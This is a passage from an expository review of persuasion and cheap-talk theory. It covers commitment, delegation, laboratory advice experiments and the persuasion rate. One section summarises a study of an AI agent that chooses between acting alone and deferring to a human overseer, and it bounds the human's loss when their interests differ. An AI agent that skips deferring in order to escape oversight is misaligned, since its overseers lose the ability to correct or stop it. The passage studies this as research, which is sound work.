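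Real prosecutors come fairly close to the assumption. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the American Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that he ends up reporting everything, since he will gladly report evidence against the accused. They concede that the ruling also works against him, because he must report a witness who comes forward unexpectedly, even though he would not have chosen to. In medicine, the major journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before they enrolled any patients. In other cases the receiver can watch the evidence being produced, as when a soft drink maker runs a public taste test.

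A sender may be able to commit to one study without being able to rule out others. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this does not matter, because after the best investigation the sender would not want to generate more information. This holds if the sender must report what he finds. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who runs a public experiment and can then run more in private and hide the results. Their example is drug companies, which sometimes conceal or delay the results of trials they run after a drug's approval. They cite a finding that only 40.9% of trials due to report to the American regulator in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

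The prosecutor gains nothing from secret experiments, because he already gets his conviction when the posterior probability of guilt is 50%, and nothing can help him when it is zero. But in an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver has three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, and takes the one worth 2 when the probability of a good state is between one third and two thirds. If the public experiment leaves her in that range, the sender can privately find out the truth and disclose it only if the state is good. If she hears nothing more, she then has reason to suspect a bad result, and trusts the public experiment less.

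The damage depends on the receiver not knowing how many experiments the sender could have run in secret. If she knows that he can run at most five more, he can run five uninformative ones and show her all the results, which proves that he has hidden nothing. If she is sufficiently unsure of the number, no equilibrium in such a case gives him what full commitment would. By contrast, *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that under general conditions a sender with no commitment power can do as well as one with full commitment, even if the receiver doesn't know how many experiments he can run. Dai and colleagues point out that this result shows that at least one such equilibrium exists, under a weaker definition of equilibrium than their own.

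### When the sender can sometimes tamper

Lipnowski and colleagues study a different weakness. In their model, the announced rule applies only with some probability, which they call credibility, and otherwise the sender picks the result himself, as in the game of Fréchette and colleagues.

Suppose the prosecutor's credibility is 80%. In the other 20% of cases he reports "guilty" whatever the test shows, which flags 14 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge will convict only if no more than 30 innocent defendants are flagged in total, so the announced test may wrongly flag only 16 of the remaining 56. That is an error rate of two sevenths, instead of the three sevenths allowed under full credibility. He still gets 60 convictions. As his credibility falls, he has to announce more accurate tests, until at 4/7, or about 57%, the announced test has to be perfect. Below that, his tampering alone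 flags more than 30 innocent people. A "guilty" report then leaves the judge less than 50% sure of guilt, and convictions drop from 60 to none.

Lipnowski and colleagues call this a collapse of trust. They prove that whenever there is conflict, meaning that the full truth would sometimes deny the sender his best outcome, a collapse occurs for some prior and some level of credibility. They also show that a small doubt about an otherwise fully credible sender almost never causes one, which is some reassurance for a theory that assumes full commitment.

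A receiver can even benefit from a less credible sender. In one example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a central bank report on the economy. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is more than 75% sure that it is bad, and 1 otherwise. If the bank is fully independent, the leader commissions a vague report that leaves the firm either 75% or 25% sure that the economy is good. Investment then averages 1.5, and the firm's expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report.

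If the leader can dictate the bank's result a third of the time, the firm will no longer invest 2 based on a vague report. The leader has to commission a report that reveals the truth whenever she doesn't dictate the result. Investment then averages 1.33, and the firm's expected profit rises to 0.33. If she can dictate the result any more often, even a fully revealing report cannot persuade the firm to invest 2, and she does no better than with no report.

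### When only the totals are public

Outsiders often can't see how a sender produces individual results, but they can see the totals. Many universities publish the distribution of their grades, for example. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) ask when seeing the totals is enough to keep a sender to his announced rule. The sender in their model can break the rule as long as each message comes up as often as he promised.

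In their first example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. With full commitment, the dealer would, like the prosecutor, pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones, which is 60% of all his cars. But he would rather keep a good car than a bad one. If buyers trusted his label, he could fail all the good cars and pass the same number of additional bad ones. He would still pass 60%, so nobody could detect the switch. Buyers who understand this ignore the label, and he sells nothing.

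The second example has the same numbers, but the sender is a school that wants employers to hire its students and gains more from placing a good student than a weak one. Swapping good students for weak ones would only hurt the school, so its grades remain credible. The prosecutor doesn't care whom the judge convicts, so he gains nothing from a swap, and publishing his totals works as well as full commitment. If he even slightly preferred convicting the guilty, he would be in the school's position, but if he slightly preferred convicting the innocent, perhaps because some of them were his political opponents, he would be in the dealer's.

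Contracts may also substitute for committing to a disclosure rule. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) finds that a sender who can make enforceable promises of payment, and randomize them in private, can do as well as one who makes that commitment.

### Steering a decision without changing beliefs

In all of these models, the sender influences the decision by changing what the receiver believes. *Bayesian Non-Persuasion* (Gans, 2026) shows that an institution can also steer an outcome without changing beliefs, by choosing the procedure that turns a belief into an action. Its main example is jury instructions, where a judge chooses among the permitted ways of stating the law. Suppose the jurors are 87% sure that a defendant is guilty. If one permitted wording leads them to convict at 85% and another at 90%, the judge's choice between the two determines the verdict.

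A rule against manipulating the jury's information would not stop her. Gans finds that such rules miss the most steering when beliefs are close to the threshold for a decision. There, even a small change in belief could alter the verdict, so an institution barred from altering the verdict through beliefs can hardly move them at all. It can still change the verdict through its choice of procedure if the permitted procedures lead to different verdicts near the threshold. To measure how exposed an institution is to this kind of steering, Gans scores how far the choice of procedure could push the outcome at each belief, then takes the concavification of those scores.

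The prosecutor's best investigation leaves the judge exactly 50% sure that each of 60 defendants is guilty, which is just enough to convict. If a higher court then raised the standard of proof to 51%, she would acquit all 60, though her beliefs about their guilt would not have changed. Courts do reword their standards, as Colorado did in 2022 when it revised its model instruction on reasonable doubt to refer to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. According to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, critics argue that the new phrase may inadvertently make it easier to convict.

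## When is it better to hand over the decision than to listen to advice?

So far the receiver has always kept the decision. The client in the savings example could instead open a discretionary account, where her adviser sets the share of stocks without asking her. Economists call this delegation. He would always put five percentage points too much in stocks, but she would no longer have to work out what he knows from three vague phrases. Whether delegation is better than listening depends mainly on how large his bias is and how well she knows it.

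### Formal and real authority

A decision maker can lose control of a decision without handing it over. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In its model, a subordinate recommends a project to his superior, who can overrule him. If she has studied the projects herself, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever he suggests, because she might choose something much worse on her own. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

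This happens most when the superior is overloaded or short of time. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they take no interest until it is finished.

A superior could avoid this by studying everything, but then her subordinate would do less. If she finds her best project half of the time, half of his research has no effect on the choice, so he has less reason to do any. Giving him formal authority encourages him to do more, because she can't overrule him even when she knows better. But he then picks his own favourite project instead of hers.

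Sometimes it makes no difference who has formal authority. In a model by the economists Deimen and Szalay, one division of a firm honestly reports its conclusions to another but keeps the underlying observations to itself. The second division accepts the conclusions as reported, and the outcome is the same as if the first had decided.

In the savings example, handing over the decision is different from promising to follow every recommendation. If the client makes that promise but keeps the final say, she would do better to break it and correct for the adviser's bias, so honest reporting breaks down as before. If she really can't correct him, he has no reason to exaggerate. Delegation is therefore a kind of commitment, made this time by the receiver.

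### Delegation compared with cheap talk

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision maker does better to hand over the decision than to listen to advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the savings example, an adviser with full control chooses θ + *b*, so the client's loss is always *b*². (The model lets him go above 100% by borrowing.) With a bias of five points, her loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 under the best cheap talk. Her typical error, the square root of the expected loss, falls from nearly 13 points to 5. The adviser also does better, because he gets exactly what he wants.

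The same holds for any bias small enough for cheap talk to convey something. With *N* intervals, her expected loss from cheap talk is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

The first term is what she would lose if all the intervals had the same length, and the second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths. With two or more intervals, (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term alone is at least *b*². Full delegation is therefore always better than informative cheap talk in this model.

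Once the bias reaches 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing, and the client's loss if she decides for herself is 1/12. Her loss from delegating is *b*², which stays below 1/12 until the bias reaches about 0.29, so up to that point she should still let the adviser decide.

Delegation has its largest relative advantage over cheap talk when the bias *b* is small. The loss from cheap talk is then roughly *b*/3, while the loss from delegation is proportional to *b*². Halving the bias therefore halves the loss from cheap talk but cuts the loss from delegation to a quarter.

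The client can do better still by setting a limit. Suppose she lets her adviser choose any share up to 1 − *b*, which is 95% in the example. He would like to go above 95% whenever the right share is above 90%. In those cases the right share is between 90% and 100%, so 95% is her own best guess. Below that range he still overshoots by five points. Her expected loss is

$$b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}$$

The cap makes little difference when the bias is small, but a large one when it is big:

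| Bias | Best cheap talk | Full delegation | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.50 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.5, the cap is 50%. The adviser then always holds 50%, as the client would have done without him.

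Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision maker worse off than handing over the decision outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. If she can reject the adviser's proposals, the adviser has to consider what she will infer from them, which brings back some of the problems of cheap talk.

Dessein also finds cases where it is best to hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the adviser's bias is 20 points and the client lets a colleague with a bias of 15 points decide. The adviser and the colleague are only five points apart, so the adviser's messages can distinguish three intervals. The client loses 0.0159 because those messages are vague and 0.0225 because the colleague is biased. The total, 0.0384, is slightly less than the 0.04 she would lose by delegating to the adviser directly, though a cap would be better for her than either.

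### Why an unknown or large bias weakens the case

These figures assume that the client knows the adviser's bias. If nine advisers in ten have a bias of five points, the tenth has a bias of 40, and she can't tell them apart, her average loss from full delegation rises to 0.0183, about seven times what it was before. The rare adviser accounts for almost nine tenths of that loss, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. The best cap falls from 95% to about 86%, which reduces her loss to 0.0123.

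Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) explain in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that cheap talk can become more informative when the size and direction of the conflict depend on facts that only the adviser knows. In that case, either delegating or listening can be better. Listening can also be better if the adviser knows only part of what matters, or if the decision maker has information of her own, which nobody uses under full delegation.

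If the adviser's bias is known but large, full delegation is worse than ignoring the adviser. In a study of firms and their subsidiaries, Foerster and Habermacher find that a decision maker may keep authority and accept noisy communication when their objectives differ considerably from the expert's.

The model also leaves out disasters. An adviser with a five-point bias causes the client the same small, tolerable loss whatever the facts are. If he could also place a bet that might wipe out her savings, she could learn little from his average bias about the risk of giving him control. She would have to rule out that bet in advance, which she could do only if she knew it existed.

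### An experiment with managers and workers

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested the choice between communication and delegation at the University of Amsterdam, with 466 participants as managers and workers. Each pair had to choose one of three projects, A, B or C. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both did best with the same project, which was A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. In the fourth, their interests conflicted. The manager earned 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, while the worker earned 10, 80 and 120.

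The manager could either hear a message from the worker and choose a project herself, or let the worker choose from a list of projects she allowed. The chance of conflict was 25%, 40% or 60%, depending on the session.

Allowing C gains the manager 90 points in the third situation, where the next best project pays her only 10, but costs her 70 in the conflict. She should therefore allow it when conflict is unlikely. The next table gives the average points that each degree of freedom would earn her if the worker always served himself, which follow from the payoffs. In brackets is the share of managers who chose it in rounds where they had to delegate:

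| Chance of conflict | One project | Two projects | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 (5%) | 67.5 (29%) | 72.5 (66%) |
| 40% | 64 (23%) | 70 (64%) | 60 (14%) |
| 60% | 83 (42%) | 73 (45%) | 43 (13%) |

Managers restricted workers more as conflict became more likely, roughly as the theory predicts, though many gave workers too much freedom when the probability of conflict was 60%. Their caution was justified, because workers with a free choice picked C in about 75% to 87% of conflicts, even though it left the manager with 10 points. Restricted workers rarely took revenge. When they could choose only A or B and C would have been best for both worker and manager, 10% or fewer picked A, which gave both nothing.

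When managers could choose between the two arrangements, they usually kept the decision. They did so 63% of the time when the chance of conflict was 25%, 65% when it was 40% and 71% when it was 60%, though this trend was not statistically significant. In some later rounds, the only alternative was to let the worker choose freely among all three projects. Managers then kept the decision 85% of the time at a 40% chance of conflict and 94% at 60%.

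They did not necessarily fail to see the value of delegation, because Dessein's result relies on the decision maker having a single best response to whatever she believes. In this game, she can be indifferent and choose unpredictably. In one equilibrium, a manager who hears that C is best chooses C seven times out of eleven and A otherwise. In a conflict, a worker then expects 80 points whether he asks for C or for the compromise, B, so he sometimes asks for B, which is better for her. With a 40% chance of conflict, this equilibrium earns her about 75 points on average, compared with 70 from the best restricted delegation. Managers in the experiment also gained significantly more from communication than from delegation at that level of conflict, but the difference was not significant at the other two levels.

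Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they claimed that B or C was best for both, except in 2% to 12% of cases, where they admitted the conflict or declined to give information. When the chance of conflict was 60%, the simple theory predicts babbling, but the workers' messages still carried a lot of information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers could explain this. If B is best for both, a worker earns nothing when the manager picks A, so he gains from telling the truth if even a few managers will believe him. With a 60% chance of conflict, however, managers would have earned more by ignoring the workers and always choosing A.

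The experiment has some weaknesses. The first half of the data dates from 2014, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof did not preregister the study. The sessions with the lowest and highest chances of conflict also followed slightly different rules.

### An AI agent that can act or ask

In the Amsterdam experiment, the manager decided how much freedom the worker had. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an AI agent that decides when to give the human a say. At each step, the agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or checks ("oversee"). Both choose at the same time. The human can replace the agent's action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees, so the human's control depends on the agent's willingness to defer. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced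 intervention would be impractical or impossible.

They then look for conditions under which a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't hurt the human. Write π for each party's policy, meaning its rule for choosing at every step, and *V* for the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. The first condition is that the game has a shared "potential" Φ, so that the two values take the form

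$$V_{AI}=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U_{AI}(\pi_H),\qquad V_H=\Phi(\pi_{AI},\pi_H)+U_H(\pi_{AI})$$

If the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation, *U*<sub>AI</sub> stays the same because it depends only on the human's policy, so any gain to the agent must come from a rise in Φ, which benefits the human equally. The human's value could still fall if *U*<sub>H</sub> fell, but the second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, rules this out. It means the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The assumption could fail if, for example, the human learned something useful about the agent's aims from each request.

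The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, but then anything that helps one helps the other by definition. Overman and Bayati used such a reward in their main tests. In one, they trained two language models to play the agent and the human in scenarios where an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. In scenarios held back from training, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% at safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw at nearly the same rates. This is good evidence that two such systems can learn to coordinate without discussing it, but not evidence about real supervisors or an agent with aims of its own. Overman and Bayati present their method as a complement to outside monitoring of agents that might be hostile.

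They do prove weaker guarantees for cases where interests differ. If each party's reward at any step differs from a common reward by at most κ, then the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by switching to playing. Here γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative to the present one's. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 400κ, so even a small difference at each step can allow a large loss. A supervisor who doesn't know κ can't use the bound, and is in the same position as a client who can't tell which adviser has the 40-point bias.

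## Do people in laboratory experiments advise and listen as the models predict?

Records of real advice rarely show what the adviser believed. During the technology bubble, the Merrill Lynch analyst Henry Blodget rated stocks on a scale from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell), and between 1999 and 2001 he gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5. Private emails to other analysts provide the evidence that he thought less of one company than his public rating implied. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) begins with his case and then turns to a laboratory game, in which the experimenters know the truth because their computer draws it.

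In a typical experiment, students sit at separate computers, and each plays either sender or receiver for the whole session. In every round the computer pairs them anonymously, draws a state at random and shows it only to the sender. The sender sends a message, the receiver takes an action, and both earn points that the experimenters later convert into cash. The pairs usually change after each round so that nobody can build a reputation with a particular partner. Because the experimenters record the state, the message and the action, they can measure separately how far senders depart from the truth and how far receivers believe them.

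In the game that Wang and colleagues used, the state is a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender reports a number, and the receiver then picks one. The receiver earns most if her pick matches the state, and the sender earns most if her pick is higher than the state by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, which both players know. Each player earns 110 points if the pick is their ideal number, 20 fewer if it is one away, and about 53 fewer if it is two away.

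### Less information passes as the bias grows

The main prediction of Crawford and Sobel's model is that advice becomes less informative as interests diverge. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission*, were the first to test it, and found that receivers' actions matched the state less often as the two sides' preferences moved apart. Later experiments have repeatedly confirmed this. The next table gives the results of Wang and colleagues for 45 rounds with students at the California Institute of Technology. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium that survives small changes to the game:

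| Bias | Correlation of state and action: predicted | Observed | Receiver's average points: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 110.0 | 101.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, yet the receivers' choices still partly followed the truth. Economists call this over-communication. Cai and Wang (2006) had already found in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* that senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than in the most informative equilibrium. Hsieh and Wang (2016) found a similar pattern among Taiwanese subjects in *Cheap Talk Games*.

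The extra information helped receivers surprisingly little. With a bias of 2, they earned almost exactly what they would have by ignoring every message and choosing 3, probably because they trusted the messages too much. The correlation between the message and the receiver's action was 0.58, while the correlation between the state and the message was only 0.34. Cai and Wang also found average payoffs very close to the equilibrium prediction, and managers in the Amsterdam delegation experiment would have done better to ignore their workers when conflict was likely. With a bias of 1, Wang and colleagues' subjects conveyed less than the best equilibrium would have allowed, so the evidence for over-communication comes mainly from large conflicts of interest.

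### Lying aversion or limited reasoning

Senders may tell the truth because they dislike lying, or because they have not thought through how the receiver will interpret what they say. There is good evidence that some people dislike lying. In a 2005 experiment by Uri Gneezy, people turned down a gain that required a lie more often than the same gain when no lie was needed. In Kartik's model, senders who dislike lying exaggerate, but their messages still inform the receiver.

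The usual model of limited reasoning is level-k, where *k* is the number of steps a person thinks ahead. Suppose the sender has a bias of 1. A level-0 sender reports the state. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe him, so he adds one. A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts one, so a level-2 sender adds two. If everyone continued this reasoning far enough, they would reach equilibrium. Most people stop after a step or two, so their messages still rise with the state and a receiver can learn something from them.

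The two explanations often predict the same messages, so Wang and colleagues also tracked where senders looked on the screen. Senders spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true state as on those for each other state, which suggests that they had trouble taking the view of a receiver who doesn't know the true state. With a bias of 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies, whereas one would expect the opposite if guilt were keeping people honest. Senders' pupils widened more for larger lies, which could reflect either guilt or mental effort. Only ten senders in the main design gave usable eye data, and Wang and colleagues call their results exploratory.

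Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared the explanations more directly, with 240 students in Hong Kong. In their main game, the state is Blue or Green with equal probability. The receiver can take a safe action that pays her 50 points, or bet on Blue or Green, which pays 80 if she is right and 10 if she is wrong. The sender wants her to bet on Blue when the state is Blue and to play safe when it is Green. When the state is Green, he would also rather she bet wrongly on Blue than correctly on Green. In equilibrium she learns nothing and always plays safe.

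In the experiment, receivers earned 57.56 points on average, so senders did convey some information. When the state was Blue, 93% of senders said "Blue", which was both true and in their interest. When it was Green, only about 4% said "Green", 43% lied, and 53% said "either Blue or Green". This last statement was true, but it strongly suggested that the state was Green, because senders almost never used it when the state was Blue. About half of the receivers who heard it still played safe, as the senders wanted.

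Most of the students worked in teams of two. Before choosing, each wrote advice to a teammate and predicted what the other side would do, which showed the experimenters how they reasoned. For the great majority of truthful senders, telling the truth was in their own interest given what they expected receivers to do. Students also reported dice rolls in a separate task with no receiver to mislead, and their honesty there did little to predict their honesty as senders. Senders behaved much the same whether or not they knew that the round would count towards the receiver's pay. Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of over-communication. Their evidence is the strongest on this question, but it doesn't rule out lying aversion. *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*, by Chung and Harbaugh, reports an experiment on product recommendations in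 which most subjects had a limited reluctance to lie.

### Advisers whom the receiver suspects

Chung and Harbaugh tested a version of the two-product game in which one product is good, the other is worthless, and the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values walking away. In this version, narrowing the gap between commissions helps the buyer because the seller lies less, whereas in the earlier example it did nothing for the buyer. If each product is worth 1 when good and product A pays 50% more commission, a seller with no dislike of lying recommends A in half of the cases where B is better. Buyers then follow a recommendation of A two thirds as often as a recommendation of B, which makes the seller indifferent between them. If A pays only 10% more, the seller lies in a tenth of those cases.

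Because people differ in how much they dislike lying, Chung and Harbaugh tested the direction of each effect rather than its exact size. Experts recommended the product with the higher commission more often, and buyers were less likely to accept that recommendation, discounting it slightly more than they should have. When commissions were equal but buyers already leaned towards one product, experts pandered to them by recommending that product, and buyers partly discounted this advice too.

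When buyers didn't know whether an expert earned more by selling A, biased experts lied more often, and unbiased experts steered buyers towards B even when A was better. A recommendation of B looked disinterested and was more likely to produce a sale. Buyers do not seem to have discounted these recommendations enough. Telling buyers about commissions therefore helped in this experiment, although Chung and Harbaugh note that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had found the opposite in 2005. In that study, receivers discounted the advice too little after disclosure, and some advisers seemed to feel freer to exaggerate.

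An adviser who shares the receiver's interests may still have to recommend something other than the best action if she doesn't trust him. Ballyk (2025), in *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests*, studied this problem with three possible actions. The receiver starts at action 1, and her payoff falls with the distance between her action and the right one. Her adviser may be a person who shares her interests or a computer that always recommends action 3. She would accept a recommendation of 2, but she would reject a recommendation of 3 as probably the computer's and stay at 1. When 3 is right, a human adviser should therefore recommend 2, which moves her closer to it.

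In the first round, only 21% of senders followed this strategy, while 63% recommended the right action every time and had their advice rejected when it mattered most. After twenty rounds of feedback, still only 45% shaded their advice. Ballyk then asked senders what they would recommend to a receiver who accepts 2 and rejects 3, and 78% gave the best answer. Most of them seem willing to recommend something other than the right action, so a dislike of lying can't explain the earlier mistakes.

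In a separate treatment, Ballyk asked senders to predict receivers' most common response before they gave advice. Most predicted it correctly, and the share who advised well was between 36% and 84% higher than in the same rounds of the main treatment. It seems people often know how a listener will react but don't use this knowledge unless something brings it to mind.

This finding complicates the results from Hong Kong, because Lafky and colleagues also asked their teams for predictions before they chose, which may have made senders more strategic. Senders who worked alone and weren't asked for predictions said "Green" 17% of the time, compared with 4% in the teams. Working in a team could also explain some of that difference.

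### Messages in people's own words

Most experiments restrict senders to a few fixed messages, often numbers. This could artificially create over-communication, because a sender who has to name a number can't easily be as vague as the adviser in the savings example, whose credible messages were "few", "some" and "a lot". Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, therefore gave half of their groups a slider and the other half an empty text box. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the sender wanted the receiver's action to be 40 or 80 points above it.

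The experimenters expected senders to convey less with free text than with numbers, but the senders conveyed more. The correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. In both conditions, receivers' actions were closer to the truth when the sender's bias was smaller, which is the theory's basic prediction.

Whether receivers gained depended on the bias. With a bias of 80, where babbling is the only equilibrium, their actions missed the state by an average of about 50 points with numbers and 47 with text. A receiver who ignored every message and chose 0 would also miss by about 50. With a bias of 40, the average miss fell to about 37 with numbers and 30 with text, compared with 41 in the most informative equilibrium, so over-communication did help receivers there. But everyone played the rounds with the larger bias first, so practice may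 explain part of the improvement.

Free text mostly benefited senders. With the larger bias, their average payoff was $1.16 higher than with numeric messages, while the receivers' gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Receivers who got text messages more often chose an action between the two sides' ideals, which avoided choices that were bad for both. The experiment had only 74 subjects in six sessions, and each session used only one kind of message, so these comparisons are less certain than the number of rounds suggests.

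Brandts and Cooper (2025), in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*, found a much larger effect in a game with a manager and two agents. All three gain if the agents coordinate, but the agents prefer different outcomes, and only they know which outcome would produce the largest total payoff. If the manager decides, the agents have reason to lie to her. In the game's only equilibrium in pure strategies, she learns nothing and imposes a safe compromise.

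When agents could send only fixed messages, managers did about as well as this compromise. When all three could chat freely and the manager made the decision, the agents almost never lied, and the groups achieved about half of the possible gain over the compromise. When the manager delegated the decision to the agents, free chat did no better than the compromise, because the agents tended to settle for it themselves. Agents limited to fixed messages lied more when lying paid more, but this pattern disappeared when they could chat and the manager decided.

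Brandts and Cooper can't fully explain this. In a follow-up, they kept fixed messages but added several features of chat, including the chance for one agent to point out the other's lies. This reduced lying by less than half as much as real chat did and didn't improve the groups' results. Unlike in most cheap-talk experiments, the groups also stayed together for many rounds, which may have made honesty more worthwhile. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain between strangers.

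### Commitment and verifiable evidence

Fréchette and colleagues had 384 students at New York University play their game, in which the sender announces a reporting rule and may secretly replace it once he knows the facts. The computer draws a ball from an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the colour, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red. The announced rule applied with probability 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the session. Senders could misreport the colour in half the sessions and could only withhold it in the rest.

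A fully committed sender does best with the prosecutor's strategy, which here means reporting "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. To measure how much information senders provided, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the true colour and the guess that a perfect user of Bayes' rule would make:

| Sender's options | 20% commitment: predicted / observed | 80% commitment: predicted / observed | 100% commitment: predicted / observed |
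|---|---|---|---|
| Can only withhold | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.77 |
| Can misreport | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only withhold information less informative. Many senders understood the temptation to go back on a rule. At 80% commitment, those who could lie announced rules with an average score of 0.43, but the rules they chose after seeing the ball scored only 0.02. Receivers responded strongly to the announced rule when it was binding and hardly at all when it probably wasn't.

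The sizes were further from the predictions. Under full commitment, the two kinds of sender should score equally on informativeness, but those who could only withhold scored more than twice as high. A general dislike of lying can't explain this, because it would not make senders less informative than predicted when they could lie. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind", meaning that they announce the rule they would use if nothing bound them. This would explain why senders were more informative than predicted when they could only withhold and less informative when they could lie. In the first case, a commitment-blind sender promises to reveal every red ball, which tells the receiver everything. In the second, he promises to say "red" every time, which tells her nothing.

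Senders may struggle partly because designing a reporting rule is harder than sending a message. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Nguyen in which senders chose from a short menu of ready-made rules, and a large share chose well. A drug company with statisticians may be more like those senders than like a student designing a rule with two sliders. Verifiable evidence helped receivers even where theory predicts no benefit.

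### Students, small stakes and known biases

Professionals might be less truthful than the students in these experiments. Wang and colleagues' subjects earned between $12 and $27, plus a fee for showing up, and those of Fréchette and colleagues averaged $36.55 for a session of about 100 minutes. A broker can earn far more from a single sale, and has often had years to learn what clients will believe. People who are good at persuasion may also be more likely to choose such work. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, play moved slightly towards equilibrium over the 45 rounds, and *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) found that exaggeration grew over time when two senders competed. But professionals also face lawsuits, regulators and returning clients, which most of these experiments leave out.

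Experimenters also usually tell the receiver exactly what the sender stands to gain, whereas the bond buyers of 2008 had to look up their brokers' commissions. Chung and Harbaugh's results suggest that advice gets worse when receivers are unsure of the bias, even though the buyers in their experiment knew which biases were possible.

Receivers in these games also have little reason to hold an opinion of their own. The experimenters tell both sides the odds, and they have no long-standing beliefs about the colour of a ball. A voter or an investor may have a firm view before the message arrives, and may think the sender is wrong without thinking he is lying.

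## Do messages change real decisions mainly where the parties disagree?

A message can change a decision only if the receiver would otherwise have chosen something else. The prosecutor, for example, gains nothing from an investigation if the judge already agrees with him, and gains most if she disagrees only mildly. When her prior probability of guilt is below the 50% threshold, his best investigation leads to conviction at twice that rate. He wins 20% of cases when her prior is 10%, 60% when it is 30% and 90% when it is 45%.

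Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know what each receiver believed before getting the message. Someone who buys a product after seeing an advertisement may have already planned to buy it. Field studies therefore need a measure that accounts for people who would have done the same without the message.

### The persuasion rate

The usual measure is the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message who change their choice, among those who would not have made that choice anyway. Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow set it out in *Persuasion*, their 2010 survey of the evidence. For an experiment with a treatment group *T* and a control group *C*, the rate is

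$$f=\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

Here *y* is the share of a group who do what the sender wants, *e* is the share who receive the message, and *y*₀ is the share who would do it without any message. Suppose a leaflet reaches half of the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and 24% of the treatment group buy the product compared with 20% of the control group. Only half of the treatment group got the leaflet, so the four-point difference amounts to eight points among those who did. Dividing by 0.8, the share who would not have bought anyway, gives a persuasion rate of 10%. If the shares had been 84% and 80%, the same four-point difference would give a rate of 40%.

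In the prosecutor example, *y*₀ is 0 below the threshold, so the persuasion rates are the 20%, 60% and 90% above. Once the judge would convict anyway, *y*₀ is 1 and the formula divides by zero, because nobody is left to persuade. The correction matters when many receivers would already make the desired choice without a message. This includes AI debates, where only a judge who starts with a wrong answer can improve.

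The persuasion rate is a net figure, so if a message wins some people over and puts off an equal number of others, the rate is zero even though many people changed their choice. It also doesn't show whether those who changed their choice had disagreed with the sender or had never thought about the matter. To find that out, a researcher has to ask both sides what they want before the message goes out.

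### Why a difference of opinion makes people try to persuade

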